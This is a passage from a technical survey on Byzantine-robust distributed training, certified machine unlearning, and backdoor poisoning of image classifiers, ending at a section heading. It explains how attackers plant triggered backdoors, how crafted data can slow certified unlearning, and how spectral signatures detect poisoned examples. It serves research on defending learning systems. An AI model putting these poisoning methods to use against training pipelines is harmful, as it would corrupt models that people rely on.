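| 19 | 1/21 | 0.013 | 0.25 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

The hospital example corresponds to the third row. If a share p < 1/2 of the honest machines holds all the information about one parameter, then B² = (1 − p)/p. Here p is 10/90, so B² is 8 and the limit is 1/10, equal to the attackers' share. For problems of this type, the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) simplifies to f < p(n − f), which means there must be fewer attackers than honest machines with the rare information.

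### Two scenarios with the same messages

The proof of the limit generalises the hospital example. Divide the machines into three groups:

- The first f machines have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², which is lowest at z.
- The middle n − 2f machines have a flat loss, with zero gradient everywhere.
- The last f machines have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0.

In one scenario the last group is Byzantine, and the honest machines' average loss is lowest at z. In the other the first group is Byzantine, and it is lowest at 0. The Byzantine machines follow the protocol exactly but use an invented loss, so the server receives the same messages in both scenarios. Any θ it returns is at least ‖z‖/2 from at least one of z and 0.

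We still need to check that the honest machines satisfy the dissimilarity condition. In the first scenario, a share p = f/(n − f) of them have the gradient α(θ − z), and the rest have gradient zero. Their variance is p(1 − p)α²‖θ − z‖², and the squared length of their average gradient is p²α²‖θ − z‖². The ratio of the variance to the squared length is (1 − p)/p = (n − 2f)/f, and the second scenario gives the same ratio. Both scenarios are therefore allowed whenever B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). This condition does not depend on z, so the adversary can place z as far away as it likes. With 100 machines and B² = 2, the adversary needs to control 25 of them.

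(Allouah and colleagues give the middle group a slight curvature and let it shrink. Setting it to zero shortens the calculation.)

When f/n is below the limit, a flat middle group would violate the condition, so the middle machines' losses must have some curvature. This curvature pulls the two answers towards each other, and G then limits how far apart they can be. The required curvature is μ(1 − fB²/(n − 2f)), which falls to zero as f/n approaches the limit, so the error floor goes to infinity.

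### One step of descent

The matching upper bound comes from a single gradient step. Let g be the honest machines' average gradient at θ, and R the vector that the server gets from its robust rule. The server moves to θ − R/L. If the curvature of L_H is at most L, the loss changes by at most

(1/2L) · (‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²)

so the step reduces the loss whenever the error in R is shorter than the true gradient. By the definition of κ, the squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, which is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². Substituting this gives a change of at most

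(1/2L) · (κG² − (1 − κB²)‖g‖²)

If κB² is 1 or more, this bound is never negative. Moving further from the solution makes the true gradient longer, but the permitted error grows at least as fast. If κB² is below 1, the loss is certain to fall whenever ‖g‖² exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²).

The squared gradient, averaged over T steps, is at most this threshold plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. If L_H also has curvature of at least μ, the excess loss is at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) plus a term that vanishes with further training.

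The best possible coefficient is κ = f/(n − 2f). With this value, κB² < 1 is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the upper bound is exactly four times the lower bound. But Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves this coefficient. Gaucher and colleagues' version of Huber's estimator has κ = 2f/(n − 3f), which changes the condition to f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²). For B² = 2, this lowers the limit on f/n from 1/4 to 1/7.

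The bound on convergence speed also contains the factor 1 − κB², so the guarantee requires ten times as many steps when κB² is 0.9 as when it is zero. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, but left open whether every robust method must slow down.

### Why 1/21 is not a measured failure

B is hard to calculate, because the condition must hold at every θ. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a general value,

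B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest machine's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L_max is ten times μ, then B² = 19, and the theory guarantees robustness only for f/n below 1/21. With 100 machines, that means at most four attackers, even with the best possible κ.

Five attackers would not necessarily defeat the training, because the formula gives a value of B² that is always large enough, and the data may satisfy the condition with a much smaller one. If all the honest machines hold identical data, their gradients agree everywhere, so B is zero, but the formula still gives 19 when L_max/μ is 10. If children's hospitals made up a tenth of the honest machines in the earlier example, L_max/μ would also be 10, but the smallest valid B² would be 9 and the limit would be 1/11. The lower bound also shows only that, for a given B, there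 is some problem on which every algorithm fails. Most problems with that B may be easier.

Gaucher and colleagues quote a slightly different bound, B² ≤ 2(L/μ − 1), for the case where every honest loss has curvature at most L. It gives B² ≤ 18 and a limit of 1/20.

### Tests on digits and regression

Allouah and colleagues looked for an empirical breakdown point by training a logistic regression on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest machines each held images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine machines sent sign-flipped gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the machines were Byzantine, which took four attackers among 14 machines.

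The experiment shows that the standard robust rules can fail with well under half the vectors coming from attackers when honest data are this different. A limit of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. Allouah and colleagues did not estimate B independently and then predict where training would fail, so the result is consistent with their formula but does not test it. The experiment also does not show that every algorithm would have failed. If each of four attackers sends the honest average reversed, the plain average of all 14 vectors still points in the right direction, with 6/14 of the correct length. Plain averaging would therefore still work under this attack, although a single huge vector would make it fail.

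In their regression tests, each honest machine had a single example. The first test used seven honest and three Byzantine machines and ran for 40,000 steps with mixing and the trimmed mean. Training converged despite four attacks, including mimic, although the uniform-G² theory offers no guarantee for least squares.

The second test used 20 honest machines and one to 19 Byzantine ones, and compared the final excess loss with the theoretical bound

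(3κ/μ) · (average squared gradient of the honest machines at θ*)

The bound was close to the loss when there were few attackers, and the two curves had similar shapes throughout. When more than a quarter of the machines were Byzantine, the bound was higher than the initial loss, so it did not guarantee that training would reduce the loss.

The comparison makes the theory look somewhat better than it is. Allouah and colleagues set κ to the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance in the same runs, so nobody could have computed this bound beforehand. They also penalized the size of θ, which kept μ at 0.38 or more, and a large μ makes the problem easier.

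### Small batches and faster methods

The theorem assumes that each honest machine computes the gradient on all its data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the analysis to random batches, whose noise has average squared length of at most σ² on each machine. The squared gradient then has a floor of order

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²)

If the machines send momentum instead of their latest gradients, the σ² part of the floor disappears, though convergence is no faster. The G² part remains, because a children's hospital differs from a general hospital in the same way at every step. Ruan and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order for rules with any coefficient κ, whereas the 2023 lower bound matched only the best possible κ.

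Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, whose squared error has a fixed part, κG², and a part proportional to the squared gradient, κB²‖g‖². This lets them apply results about gradient methods with such errors directly to training with Byzantine machines, and speed it up with accelerated methods, which also use information from earlier steps. Accelerated methods need a number of steps proportional to √(L/μ), rather than L/μ as in ordinary descent.

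Acceleration lowers the tolerance for attackers. Ordinary descent requires κB² < 1. Earlier analyses of accelerated methods required κB² to be of order μ/L or less, while the new method allows it to be of order √(μ/L) with the same order of final error. In the worst case B² is itself of order L/μ, so the tolerated share of attackers is of order μ/L for ordinary descent and (μ/L)^1.5 for the new method. With L/μ = 100, acceleration cuts the number of steps by a factor of about ten and the guaranteed tolerance from about 1% to 0.1%, ignoring constants.

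The server can also save steps if it has its own loss function, for example from a small data set, that resembles the average honest loss. The number of steps is then proportional to Δ/μ, where Δ measures how much the two losses differ in curvature. Each step requires more computation on the server, but the machines communicate less often.

### Differences that shrink with more data

The theory assumes fixed values for G and B. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how honest gradients differ during training. In their linear model, machine i has its own true parameters θᵢ*, but on every machine the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The exact gradient on machine i is then 2(θ − θᵢ*). The gradients of two honest machines i and j differ by 2(θⱼ* − θᵢ*), which does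 not depend on θ, so B is zero.

In practice each machine estimates its gradient from m examples. The variances of the inputs in that sample are slightly off, by a different amount on each machine, and the resulting disagreement between gradients fades as θ approaches the solution. These sampling errors contribute a B² of order 1/m, so for any fixed κ the machines can satisfy κB² < 1 by using more data, as long as f is below n/2. The differences between the θᵢ* still leave a permanent error proportional to κ.

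This is consistent with the 1/(2 + B²) theorem, because the assumption about the inputs rules out the hard cases. In the two-machine regression and the hospital example, the machines' inputs differ, and B stays the same however much data they collect. Toso and colleagues note that one can rescale inputs to meet the assumption if their covariance is known and has full rank. But the children's hospitals' inputs never vary in the first direction, so no rescaling could give them variance 1 there.

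The required amount of data can also be large, because it grows with (R² + 1)², where R is the greatest possible length of an input. Inputs with variance 1 in each of d coordinates have an average squared length of d, so R² is at least d and the required amount of data grows at least as fast as d². For d = 100, every machine needs about 10,000 new examples at every step, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theory does not yet cover machines that reuse a fixed data set.

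### What unusual honest machines lose

Robust training aims to minimise the honest machines' average loss, which counts every honest machine equally. But a robust rule may give an unusual honest machine less influence than the others, or none.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that makes this trade-off easy to see. It ignores vectors beyond a certain distance, whereas clipping, as in Huber's estimator, shortens distant vectors but still lets them affect the result. In their two-dimensional illustration, ten honest vectors were scattered around (0, 0) and nine Byzantine ones lay near (10, 10). The estimate from clipping moved away from the honest mean even when it started there, while the estimate from their rule converged to the honest mean.

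An honest machine beyond that distance also loses its influence. In their analysis, the squared cut-off distance around the honest mean is (n − f)/f times the honest vectors' average squared distance from it. At most f honest machines can lie that far out, so in the worst case as many honest machines as attackers may have no influence. Wang and colleagues report that the rule stays robust if the server assumes that about half of the machines are Byzantine, which is convenient when f is unknown. But the squared cut-off is then about equal to the average squared distance, and every honest machine further out has no influence.

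Ignoring distant vectors also cannot improve the worst case. By their formula, clipping's squared bias is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance when a moderate number of outliers all lie in the same direction, and no rule can guarantee a smaller factor. Their rule therefore has an advantage only when the outliers are clearly separate from the honest vectors.

Average accuracy can hide much larger losses for some groups. In Malinovsky and colleagues' image experiment, the adaptive attack lowered Muon's accuracy by 14 points overall but by 47 points on its worst class. The experiment does not separate the harm done by the attackers from any harm done by the robust rule.

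One reply is that machines with different data should not have to share a single model. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study methods that estimate a separate model for each machine as well as a common one. Suppose there are K machines with m examples each, a share ε of the machines is corrupted, and each honest machine's parameters lie within h of a common centre. When the task is to estimate the mean of normal data, no method can have a worst-case error on an honest machine below the order of

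√(d/(mK)) + min(h, √(d/m)) + ε/√m

The first term is the sampling error after pooling all the data. The second is the error added when a machine's data differ from the others', and it never exceeds √(d/m), the error the machine would have if it used only its own data. A children's hospital with enough records can therefore limit its error by relying on its own data, while a small one still depends on the other hospitals.

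A popular approach gives each machine its own parameters but penalises their distance from a shared centre. Tian and colleagues prove that many such penalties have a corruption error of order ε√(d/m) instead of ε/√m. The geometric median has the same extra factor of √d, and for one common penalty the estimated centre approaches the geometric median as the penalty weakens. Methods that give each machine a suspicion score and drop those with the highest scores have the same problem.

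With 10,000 machines, 10,000 examples on each, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the corruption error is of order 0.01 for the penalised methods, while the lower bound is 0.001. The pooled sampling error is also about 0.001, so the corruption error would make up most of the total if the honest machines were nearly alike. If h were 0.05, the corruption error would hardly matter. Tian and colleagues remove the extra factor of √d by filtering the machines' gradients at every step, and their method matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors in a wide range of cases.

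*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* by Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) divides the model itself. All the machines share a nonlinear function that turns inputs into features, and each machine has its own linear function, called a head, that turns the features into predictions. Each round has three steps:

1. Every machine fits its head to one batch of its own data, keeping the shared features fixed.
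2. It uses a second batch to compute the gradient for the shared features, and sends the server a running average of these gradients.
3. The server combines the averages with a robust rule and updates the features.

When the shared features are right, each honest machine can fit its own data up to noise, so all the honest gradients are close to zero. Differences between the heads then cause no permanent error, and the terms in the bound shrink with more examples or more rounds. A single common model still has an error proportional to κG² however long it trains.

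The result assumes that the honest machines have features in common and that each machine fits its head exactly, and it still places an upper limit on κ. A personal head doesn't help if the shared features lack something that only a few machines need. If only the ten children's hospitals need a feature, ten Byzantine machines can still support a false version of it, and the server can't tell which group is honest.

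## Unlearning data that differ from the rest (2021 onwards)

Robust methods limit the influence of outliers that nobody can identify. Sometimes the trainer finds out after training which examples should not have been used, for example when a patient withdraws consent, a user invokes the right to erasure in European data-protection law, or a hospital discovers that one of its scanners was faulty. Deleting the records does not remove what the model has already learned from them.

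The trainer could start again without the examples to be removed, but this means repeating the whole training run. Machine unlearning aims for nearly the same result with less computation, usually by starting from the existing model. Of the n training examples, the f to be removed form the forget set and the rest form the retain set.

### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning compares two procedures. One trains on all n examples and then unlearns the forget set, while the other trains on the retain set alone. Both add random noise to the parameters, so each produces a probability distribution over models. If the two distributions are close enough, someone who sees the final parameters can't tell with confidence whether the model was ever trained on the forget set.

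The unlearning budget, ρ, is the permitted difference between the distributions. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) defines it with the Rényi divergence. If both distributions are normal with variance s² in every direction, and their centres are a distance Δ apart, then ρ = Δ²/(2s²). With ρ = 1, an observer who knows both centres and sees one model can guess which procedure produced it 76% of the time. With ρ = 0.01 the figure is 53%, barely better than chance. Most other papers instead bound the ratio of any outcome's probabilities under the two procedures, apart from a small failure probability δ.

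*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh, 2021) introduced deletion capacity, the largest number f of examples that can be deleted while the excess risk stays below a target α, even when they are the f examples whose removal does the most harm. Allouah and colleagues call this the utility capacity and add a computational capacity, the largest number of deletions possible in a given computing time. Neither capacity is informative alone, because one can retrain if time is unlimited, and one can return a fixed model that ignores the data if the error is unlimited.

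### Optimise again, then add noise

Allouah and colleagues analyse a simple method that covers many earlier ones:

1. Train on all n examples until θ is within a squared distance αρ/(4Ld) of the minimum.
2. When a request arrives, start from this model and minimise the loss on the retain set to the same precision.
3. Add normal noise with variance α/(2Ld) to each of the d parameters.

A model trained on the retain set alone would stop equally close to the same minimum. The squared distance between the two models before noise is therefore at most αρ/(Ld). Dividing this bound by twice the noise variance gives ρ. The average squared length of the noise is α/(2L) whatever the dimension, so the noise raises the loss on the retain set by at most α/4 on average.

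The argument requires the loss on each possible retain set to have a single minimum, but it also applies to some non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis.

When d is large, the noise in each coordinate is small, so the optimiser has to get closer to the minimum. Gradient descent does this quickly if the loss has positive curvature. Raising d from 100 to 10,000 requires a model ten times closer to the minimum, which takes about 12 more steps when L/μ = 10.

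### How many ordinary examples one can delete

Suppose first that the forget set comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data. The deletion requests still need not be random, because the capacity covers the worst choice of f examples. If every example's gradient has norm at most R, deleting f examples moves the minimum by at most 2Rf/(μn). The excess risk is then of order 1/n + (f/n)², omitting factors of R, L and μ, so one can delete on the order of n√α examples regardless of the dimension.

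Differential privacy can make unlearning unnecessary. The trainer adds enough noise during training that no small group of examples noticeably affects the model, and then ignores deletion requests. But the noise has to hide every possible group of f examples in advance, so the error is of order f²d/(n²ρ), which limits the capacity to n√(αρ/d).

The table compares these capacities for a million examples with α = 0.01, ρ = 1 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

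| Method | Order of the capacity | Deletions | Time after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no unlearning | n√(αρ/d) | 1,000 | none |
| Newton step (2021) | n · min(α, √α·(ρ/d)^¼) | 10,000 | at least d², whatever n is |
| Optimise again, then add noise | n√α | 100,000 | nd |
| Retraining from scratch | n√α | 100,000 | nd |

The Newton step, Sekhari and colleagues' method, approximates the retain-set loss by a quadratic function around the old model and moves to that function's minimum. The approximation uses a d × d matrix of second derivatives, which has 100 million entries in this example. Training and unlearning together take time of order nd² + d^2.38. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) later tightened the analysis in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, so the method can do better than the 10,000 in the table.

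Allouah and colleagues ran a least-squares test with 20 random deletions from 10,000 examples. The error of private training grew almost in proportion to the dimension, while the error of their own method did not. Private training is even weaker without a central server. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) gives a deletion capacity for that case, which depends on the number of participating machines instead of the total number of examples.

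The n√α result assumes bounded gradients, which rules out least squares with unbounded parameters. For gradients with tails as light as those of a normal distribution, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of order f·log(n)/n on the excess risk, which guarantees a capacity of only nα/log n, or about 700 in the example. The bound is probably loose. Deleting the largest tenth of a one-dimensional normal sample moves its mean by 0.195, which gives an excess risk of 0.019 under the loss ½(θ − z)². Deleting 100,000 points from a million would therefore give about twice the target excess risk, whereas the bound allows about a hundred times the target.

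### Why robust mean estimation sets the limit

The lower bound uses the same kind of argument as lower bounds for robust estimators. Suppose every value in one population is 0, while in another a share f/n of the values are 1. If the owners of all the ones ask for deletion, only zeros remain, as in a sample from the first population. A certified method must return nearly the same model in both cases, but the true means differ by f/n. Its squared error is therefore at least of order (f/n)² in one of them, so keeping the error below α requires f to be at most of order n√α.

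There is one difference between the problems. A robust estimator never sees the inliers that an adversary removed, but an unlearning algorithm has the forget set in front of it. Regehr and colleagues worked out how much this can help. Apart from a factor that depends on L/μ, they found that the smallest achievable excess risk is of order

1/n + (f/n)² · e^(−2ρ/(d+2))

where ρ now bounds the logarithm of the probability ratio. With ρ = 1 and d = 10,000, the exponential factor is 0.9998. Seeing the forget set therefore improves accuracy only when the budget is comparable to the number of parameters.

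After a deletion request, their algorithm for such budgets usually returns a point close to the minimum for all the data, including the forget set. This satisfies the definition because the same algorithm, run on the retain set alone, has a tiny but positive chance of returning that point. So when the budget is much larger than d, a model can be certified even if it is almost the same as it was before the deletion request.

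For ordinary budgets, retraining is already as accurate as possible, to within a factor that depends on L/μ. The only possible gain is in speed. (Regehr and colleagues also found a mistake in the original proof of Allouah and colleagues' accuracy bound. Both groups have published corrected proofs, and the capacity of n√α stands.)

Unlearning saves more time when the minimum moves less. Training takes time of order nd·log(dD²/(αρ)), where D is the distance from the starting point to the solution, while unlearning takes time of order nd·log(1 + (d/(αρ))·(Rf/n)²). In the example, with D = 10 and R = 1, the logarithm is 18.4 for retraining, 0.7 for unlearning 1,000 examples and 9.2 for unlearning 100,000. Ignoring constants, deleting a thousandth of the data takes 4% as long as retraining, and deleting a tenth takes half as long.

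### One distant example

These savings depend on R, and an unusual example can have a gradient of any length. In the rod example, nine readings were 1 and the tenth was 1,000, so ordinary training gave θ = 100.9. If the person who wrote 1,000 asks for deletion, unlearning starts at a distance of 99.9 from the right answer, while retraining from θ = 0 starts at a distance of 1. With a step size of ½, each step halves the distance, so unlearning takes 17 steps to get within a thousandth of the answer and retraining takes 10. If the tenth reading had been a billion, unlearning would have taken 37 steps.

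Allouah and colleagues prove the general version for the loss ½‖θ − z‖². An example n·a away from the mean of the others moves the minimum by a, so one example can place the starting point of unlearning anywhere. The method would still reach an accurate model eventually, so its utility capacity is n − 1. Its computational capacity is zero because no fixed amount of time is guaranteed to suffice for even one deletion.

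The number of extra steps grows slowly with the example's distance, though. Moving the example ten times further away adds about 12 steps when L/μ = 10 and 115 when L/μ = 100. The trainer can also keep unlearning from taking much longer than retraining by comparing the retain-set loss at the old model with the loss at a fresh starting point, and beginning from the better one. Even so, a single bad example has removed the benefit of having a trained model.

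In *Hard to Forget* (2022), Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed how an attacker can design training data that slow down certified unlearning. The attacker contributes the data and later asks for their deletion. The fast update meant to remove them is then too inaccurate to certify, so the trainer has to retrain from scratch. Many such requests work like a denial-of-service attack, which doesn't need to reduce the model's accuracy.

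### Robust training before anyone asks

Allouah and colleagues address this by changing the original training. At every step, the trainer combines the single-example gradients with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate, and takes a step of size 1/L. Unlearning then works as before, with ordinary gradients on the retain set followed by noise. The forget set has little influence on a model trained this way, so unlearning starts close to the model it needs to reach.

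The theorem assumes that every single example's loss has curvature between μ and L, and that

f ≤ n · min(1/3, 12μ/(5(L − μ)))

The forget set may contain anything, while the retain set is a random sample from the true distribution. The method is then certified, with an excess risk of at most α if the retain set has at least on the order of 1/α examples. Unlearning takes a time of order

nd · log(1 + (d/(αρ)) · (f/n) · E)

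where E is the average squared length of the retain-set gradients at the retain-set minimum. Nothing in this expression depends on the contents of the forget set. If the model can fit the retain set perfectly, E is zero and robust training alone ends up near the right answer.

The condition on f allows a forget set of up to 27% of the data for L/μ = 10 and 2.4% for L/μ = 100. But the published proof does not support these figures. One of its steps needs κ(2L/μ − 1) to be at most ½, where κ is the bound on the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient, and κ is already more than 6f/n. Solving for f/n gives much lower limits:

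| L/μ | Limit stated in the theorem | Limit that the proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.04% |

For a million examples and L/μ = 10, this is the difference between about 267,000 deletions and 4,300. Even a rule with the best possible robustness coefficient would raise the smaller limit only from 0.43% of the examples to 2.5%. The larger limits could still be true, because the lower bounds for honest machines that differ used losses that were flat or nearly flat on most machines, while here every example's loss must have a curvature of at least μ.

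### Why the trimmed mean is good enough here

E is a trace, and the trimmed mean's main weakness in earlier applications was that it depended on the trace. With 10,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, a filter could bring θ up to 100 times closer to the solution than the trimmed mean does.

In robust gradient descent, that error stays in the final model. Here the robust stage only supplies a starting point, and the later steps on the retain set remove the error. Starting 100 times closer would save about 23 steps of unlearning when L/μ = 10. But the trainer would have to run a filter at every step of the original training, which would almost certainly take more time than it saves.

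### Tests with shifted labels

Allouah and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic linear regression with 1,000 examples and 100 inputs. They added 1,000 to the labels of 1, 100 or 450 examples, trained with and without trimming, and then unlearned those examples. Unlearning took up to ten times as many steps after training without trimming as after training with it.

Even one outlier matters in this setting, as a rough calculation shows. An input vector has a length of about 10, so a single label that is off by 1,000 moves the least-squares fit by about 10. The true parameter vector also has a length of about 10, so unlearning starts about as far from its target as retraining from zero would. With 450 outliers, the fit moves by more than 200. Their inputs point in random directions, so their effects partly cancel and they do less harm than they could.

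They repeated the test with the same three shares of shifted labels on 16,512 records from the California Housing data set, which describes districts by features such as location and population. Ordinary training again made unlearning up to ten times slower. Both methods slowed down as the forget set grew, but the robust one slowed less.

Robust training therefore worked with far more outliers than the theory covers. The largest forget sets held 45% of the data, while the theorem never allows more than a third. The theorem also doesn't cover plain least squares, because the squared loss of a single example is flat in most directions. A penalty on the size of θ would add curvature in those directions, but a small penalty makes L/μ large, and the theorem then allows only a tiny f.

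The synthetic test also used a budget of ρ = 10, at which the observer described earlier would guess right about 99% of the time. Under a stricter budget, both methods would have to get closer to the minimum. This would add a similar number of steps to each, so the ratio between them would shrink.

### What trimming does to everyone else

The trainer has to choose the trimming level before knowing who will ask for deletion. A level that is too low leaves some outliers in the average, while one that is too high discards information from ordinary examples and may exceed the theorem's limit.

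Trimming can also keep the model from learning about rare cases that nobody wants to delete, as it did with the children's hospitals. If 5% of patients have a certain disease and the trimming level is 10%, a parameter that applies only to them stays at its starting value. It changes only after somebody, possibly a healthy patient, asks to have their data deleted, because the unlearning stage uses ordinary gradients. A trainer could avoid this by deploying an ordinarily trained model and keeping the robust one as a starting point for unlearning, but would have to train two models.

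Ordinary gradients in the unlearning stage also give full weight to any outlier that nobody has asked to delete. An attacker with two extreme examples can request the deletion of one and leave the other. The remaining example pulls the retain-set minimum far from the robust starting point, so E becomes very large and unlearning takes about as long as retraining. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the retain set is clean, which is a strong assumption for a data set already found to contain outliers.

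### Newton steps under biased requests

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) studies forget sets that are unusual only as a group. For example, users in one country may exercise a new privacy right together, or many people may delete data on the same sensitive topic. Each deleted record is genuine, but the retain set no longer resembles the original data.

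They target unlearning by a single Newton step. For squared loss, the quadratic approximation is exact, so one step with the retain set's curvature reaches the minimum from any distance, even in the rod example. For other losses, the approximation gets worse as the distance grows. Existing certificates account for this by bounding how fast the curvature or gradient can change anywhere, and a looser bound requires more noise. In Guo and Cao's test on an image classifier, unlearning reduced accuracy more as the deletions became more biased.

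They therefore take several smaller Newton steps. Each step minimises the quadratic approximation inside a ball around the current θ. If the loss falls about as much as the approximation predicted, the algorithm accepts the step. Otherwise, it shrinks the ball and tries again. The ball's radius is at most the length of the gradient divided by the local curvature, so the certificate needs only local bounds.

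Guo and Cao say that existing certified methods assume random deletions. This claim is too strong for convex losses, where Sekhari and colleagues' deletion capacity already covers the worst choice of examples. Guo and Cao's own certificate uses an estimate of the local curvature, and if the estimate is too low, the noise may be too small. The bound they compute in advance on the remaining gradient starts from the gradient's initial length and adds a term for every step, so more steps loosen the bound even as they bring the model closer to the target. However, their method leaves the original training unchanged, so rare data keep their full weight until somebody asks to delete them.

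### Rewinding and reusing the forget set

Allouah and colleagues' method computes the gradient on the whole retain set at every step. Large models usually train on small random batches, and two recent papers extend certified unlearning to this kind of training.

In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) compare two starting points for unlearning. "Descending" takes K further steps on the retain set from the final model, as in the methods above. "Rewinding" goes back to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training and repeats those K steps without the forget set. In both cases, the trainer adds noise once after training and once after unlearning.

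Descending gives the tighter guarantee when the curvature is positive everywhere, but it can take longer than retraining if the original starting point was close to the solution. Rewinding always takes fewer steps than retraining. For losses with positive curvature and a fixed noise level, the required K approaches a constant as the original training run gets longer. The guarantee for rewinding also holds for nonconvex losses.

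The proof compares unlearning with retraining on batches that overlap as much as possible, and it bounds the average squared distance between the two resulting models. A certificate needs a bound that holds with high probability, and deriving one from an average multiplies the noise by 1/√δ. For δ = 0.00001, that is a factor of 316, although the average distance may be much smaller than the worst-case distance that other methods use. Rewinding also helps little against one distant example. The checkpoint comes from training that included the example, so unless K covers most of the run, the checkpoint is already far from where training without the example would have led.

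Random batches bring another difficulty. Near the solution, most steps go towards averaging out sampling noise, so a good starting point saves little. In earlier work from 2025, Van Waerebeke and colleagues had found that methods which take gradients only from the retain set are slower than retraining when the permitted error is small. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, reduce the sampling noise by using the forget set as well. Let θ* be the minimum for all the data and r = f/n. At each step they draw one retained example z and one forgotten example z′, and use

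∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ*; z) − [r/(1 − r)] · ∇ℓ(θ*; z′)

At θ*, the gradients of the retain and forget sets cancel in the overall average, so the last two terms together average to zero and the expression still has the right mean. Its variance is much lower because the first two terms nearly cancel when θ is close to θ*, and the last term has a small factor in front. For the loss ½‖θ − z‖², the first two terms reduce to θ − θ*, which has no sampling noise. If r is 1%, the only noise is then that of a forgotten example divided by 99.

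Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that for small enough errors, their method is faster than any certified method that uses only gradients and ignores the forget set. In their experiments, it also did better than uncertified methods that use the forget set. But the noise they add and the size of the region they search are both proportional to R, the bound on the length of any example's gradient, so a single extreme example can make the guarantee useless. Robust training can't simply supply a better starting point, because the last two terms average to zero only at the exact minimum for all the data, and robust training deliberately stops somewhere else.

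## Neural networks: poisoned training data and its removal (2018 onwards)

Most of the guarantees so far are for losses with positive curvature. Even a tiny network violates their assumptions. Suppose a model with parameters a and b predicts a·b·x from an input x, and the best product ab is 2. Then (1, 2), (2, 1) and (100, 0.02) fit equally well, so the loss has a curve of minima. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to b is proportional to a, so its variance is 10,000 times as large at (100, 0.02) as at (1, 2). Sever's theorem requires one bound σ² that holds at every permitted θ, and no such bound exists here unless θ = (a, b) is confined to a bounded set. For a large network, nobody can check every θ in such a set.

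Allouah and colleagues' unlearning proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is just as unrealistic. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues write in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that this assumption excludes virtually all practical networks.

The user must also supply the corruption fraction ε, which nobody knows for text or images collected from the web. Memory is another obstacle. A network with 20,000 parameters needs about 4 gigabytes to store one gradient for each of 50,000 images. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a thousand gradients take 26 terabytes.

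### Spectral signatures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured mark in the corner of a photograph. The attacker adds a few marked images with a false label to the training data. The trained network gives the false label to almost any image with the mark but classifies ordinary images correctly, so a normal accuracy test does not detect the backdoor.

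Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the planted images inside the trained network. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the representation of every training example with that label, meaning the vector of numbers that a late layer produces, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most, and score each example by its squared component along it.
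4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
5. Retrain from scratch.

This is close to one round of Sever, but it uses representations instead of gradients and treats each label separately. A representation has at most a few thousand coordinates, so memory is no longer a problem.

The method relies on training to make the outliers detectable. If a photograph of a plane carries the mark and is labelled "bird", the mark is the only good evidence for the label, so training amplifies it. The signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues also tried the robust optimisation methods of the time, a group that includes Sever, and found that they could not reliably detect the poisoned images. This is probably because the trained network fits those images well, which leaves their gradients close to zero.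 Sever missed some outliers in the spam experiment for the same reason.

If the average representations of the clean and poisoned images are a distance Δ apart, the poisoned images add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages, where ε is their share of the images with that label. This added variance is noticeable only if it exceeds the natural variance, which is at most σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that when Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, a cut-off along the direction of greatest variance misclassifies less than a share ε of either group. The required distance is 7.7σ for ε = 0.1, 11σ for ε = 0.05 and 24σ for ε = 0.01, so the guarantee requires poisoned images to be more unusual when there are fewer of them.

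They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. Before filtering, the networks in the 16 settings of their main table gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine settings, left at most 24 in six, and left 57 of 250 in one. After retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label, which increases the natural variance.

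### SPECTRE

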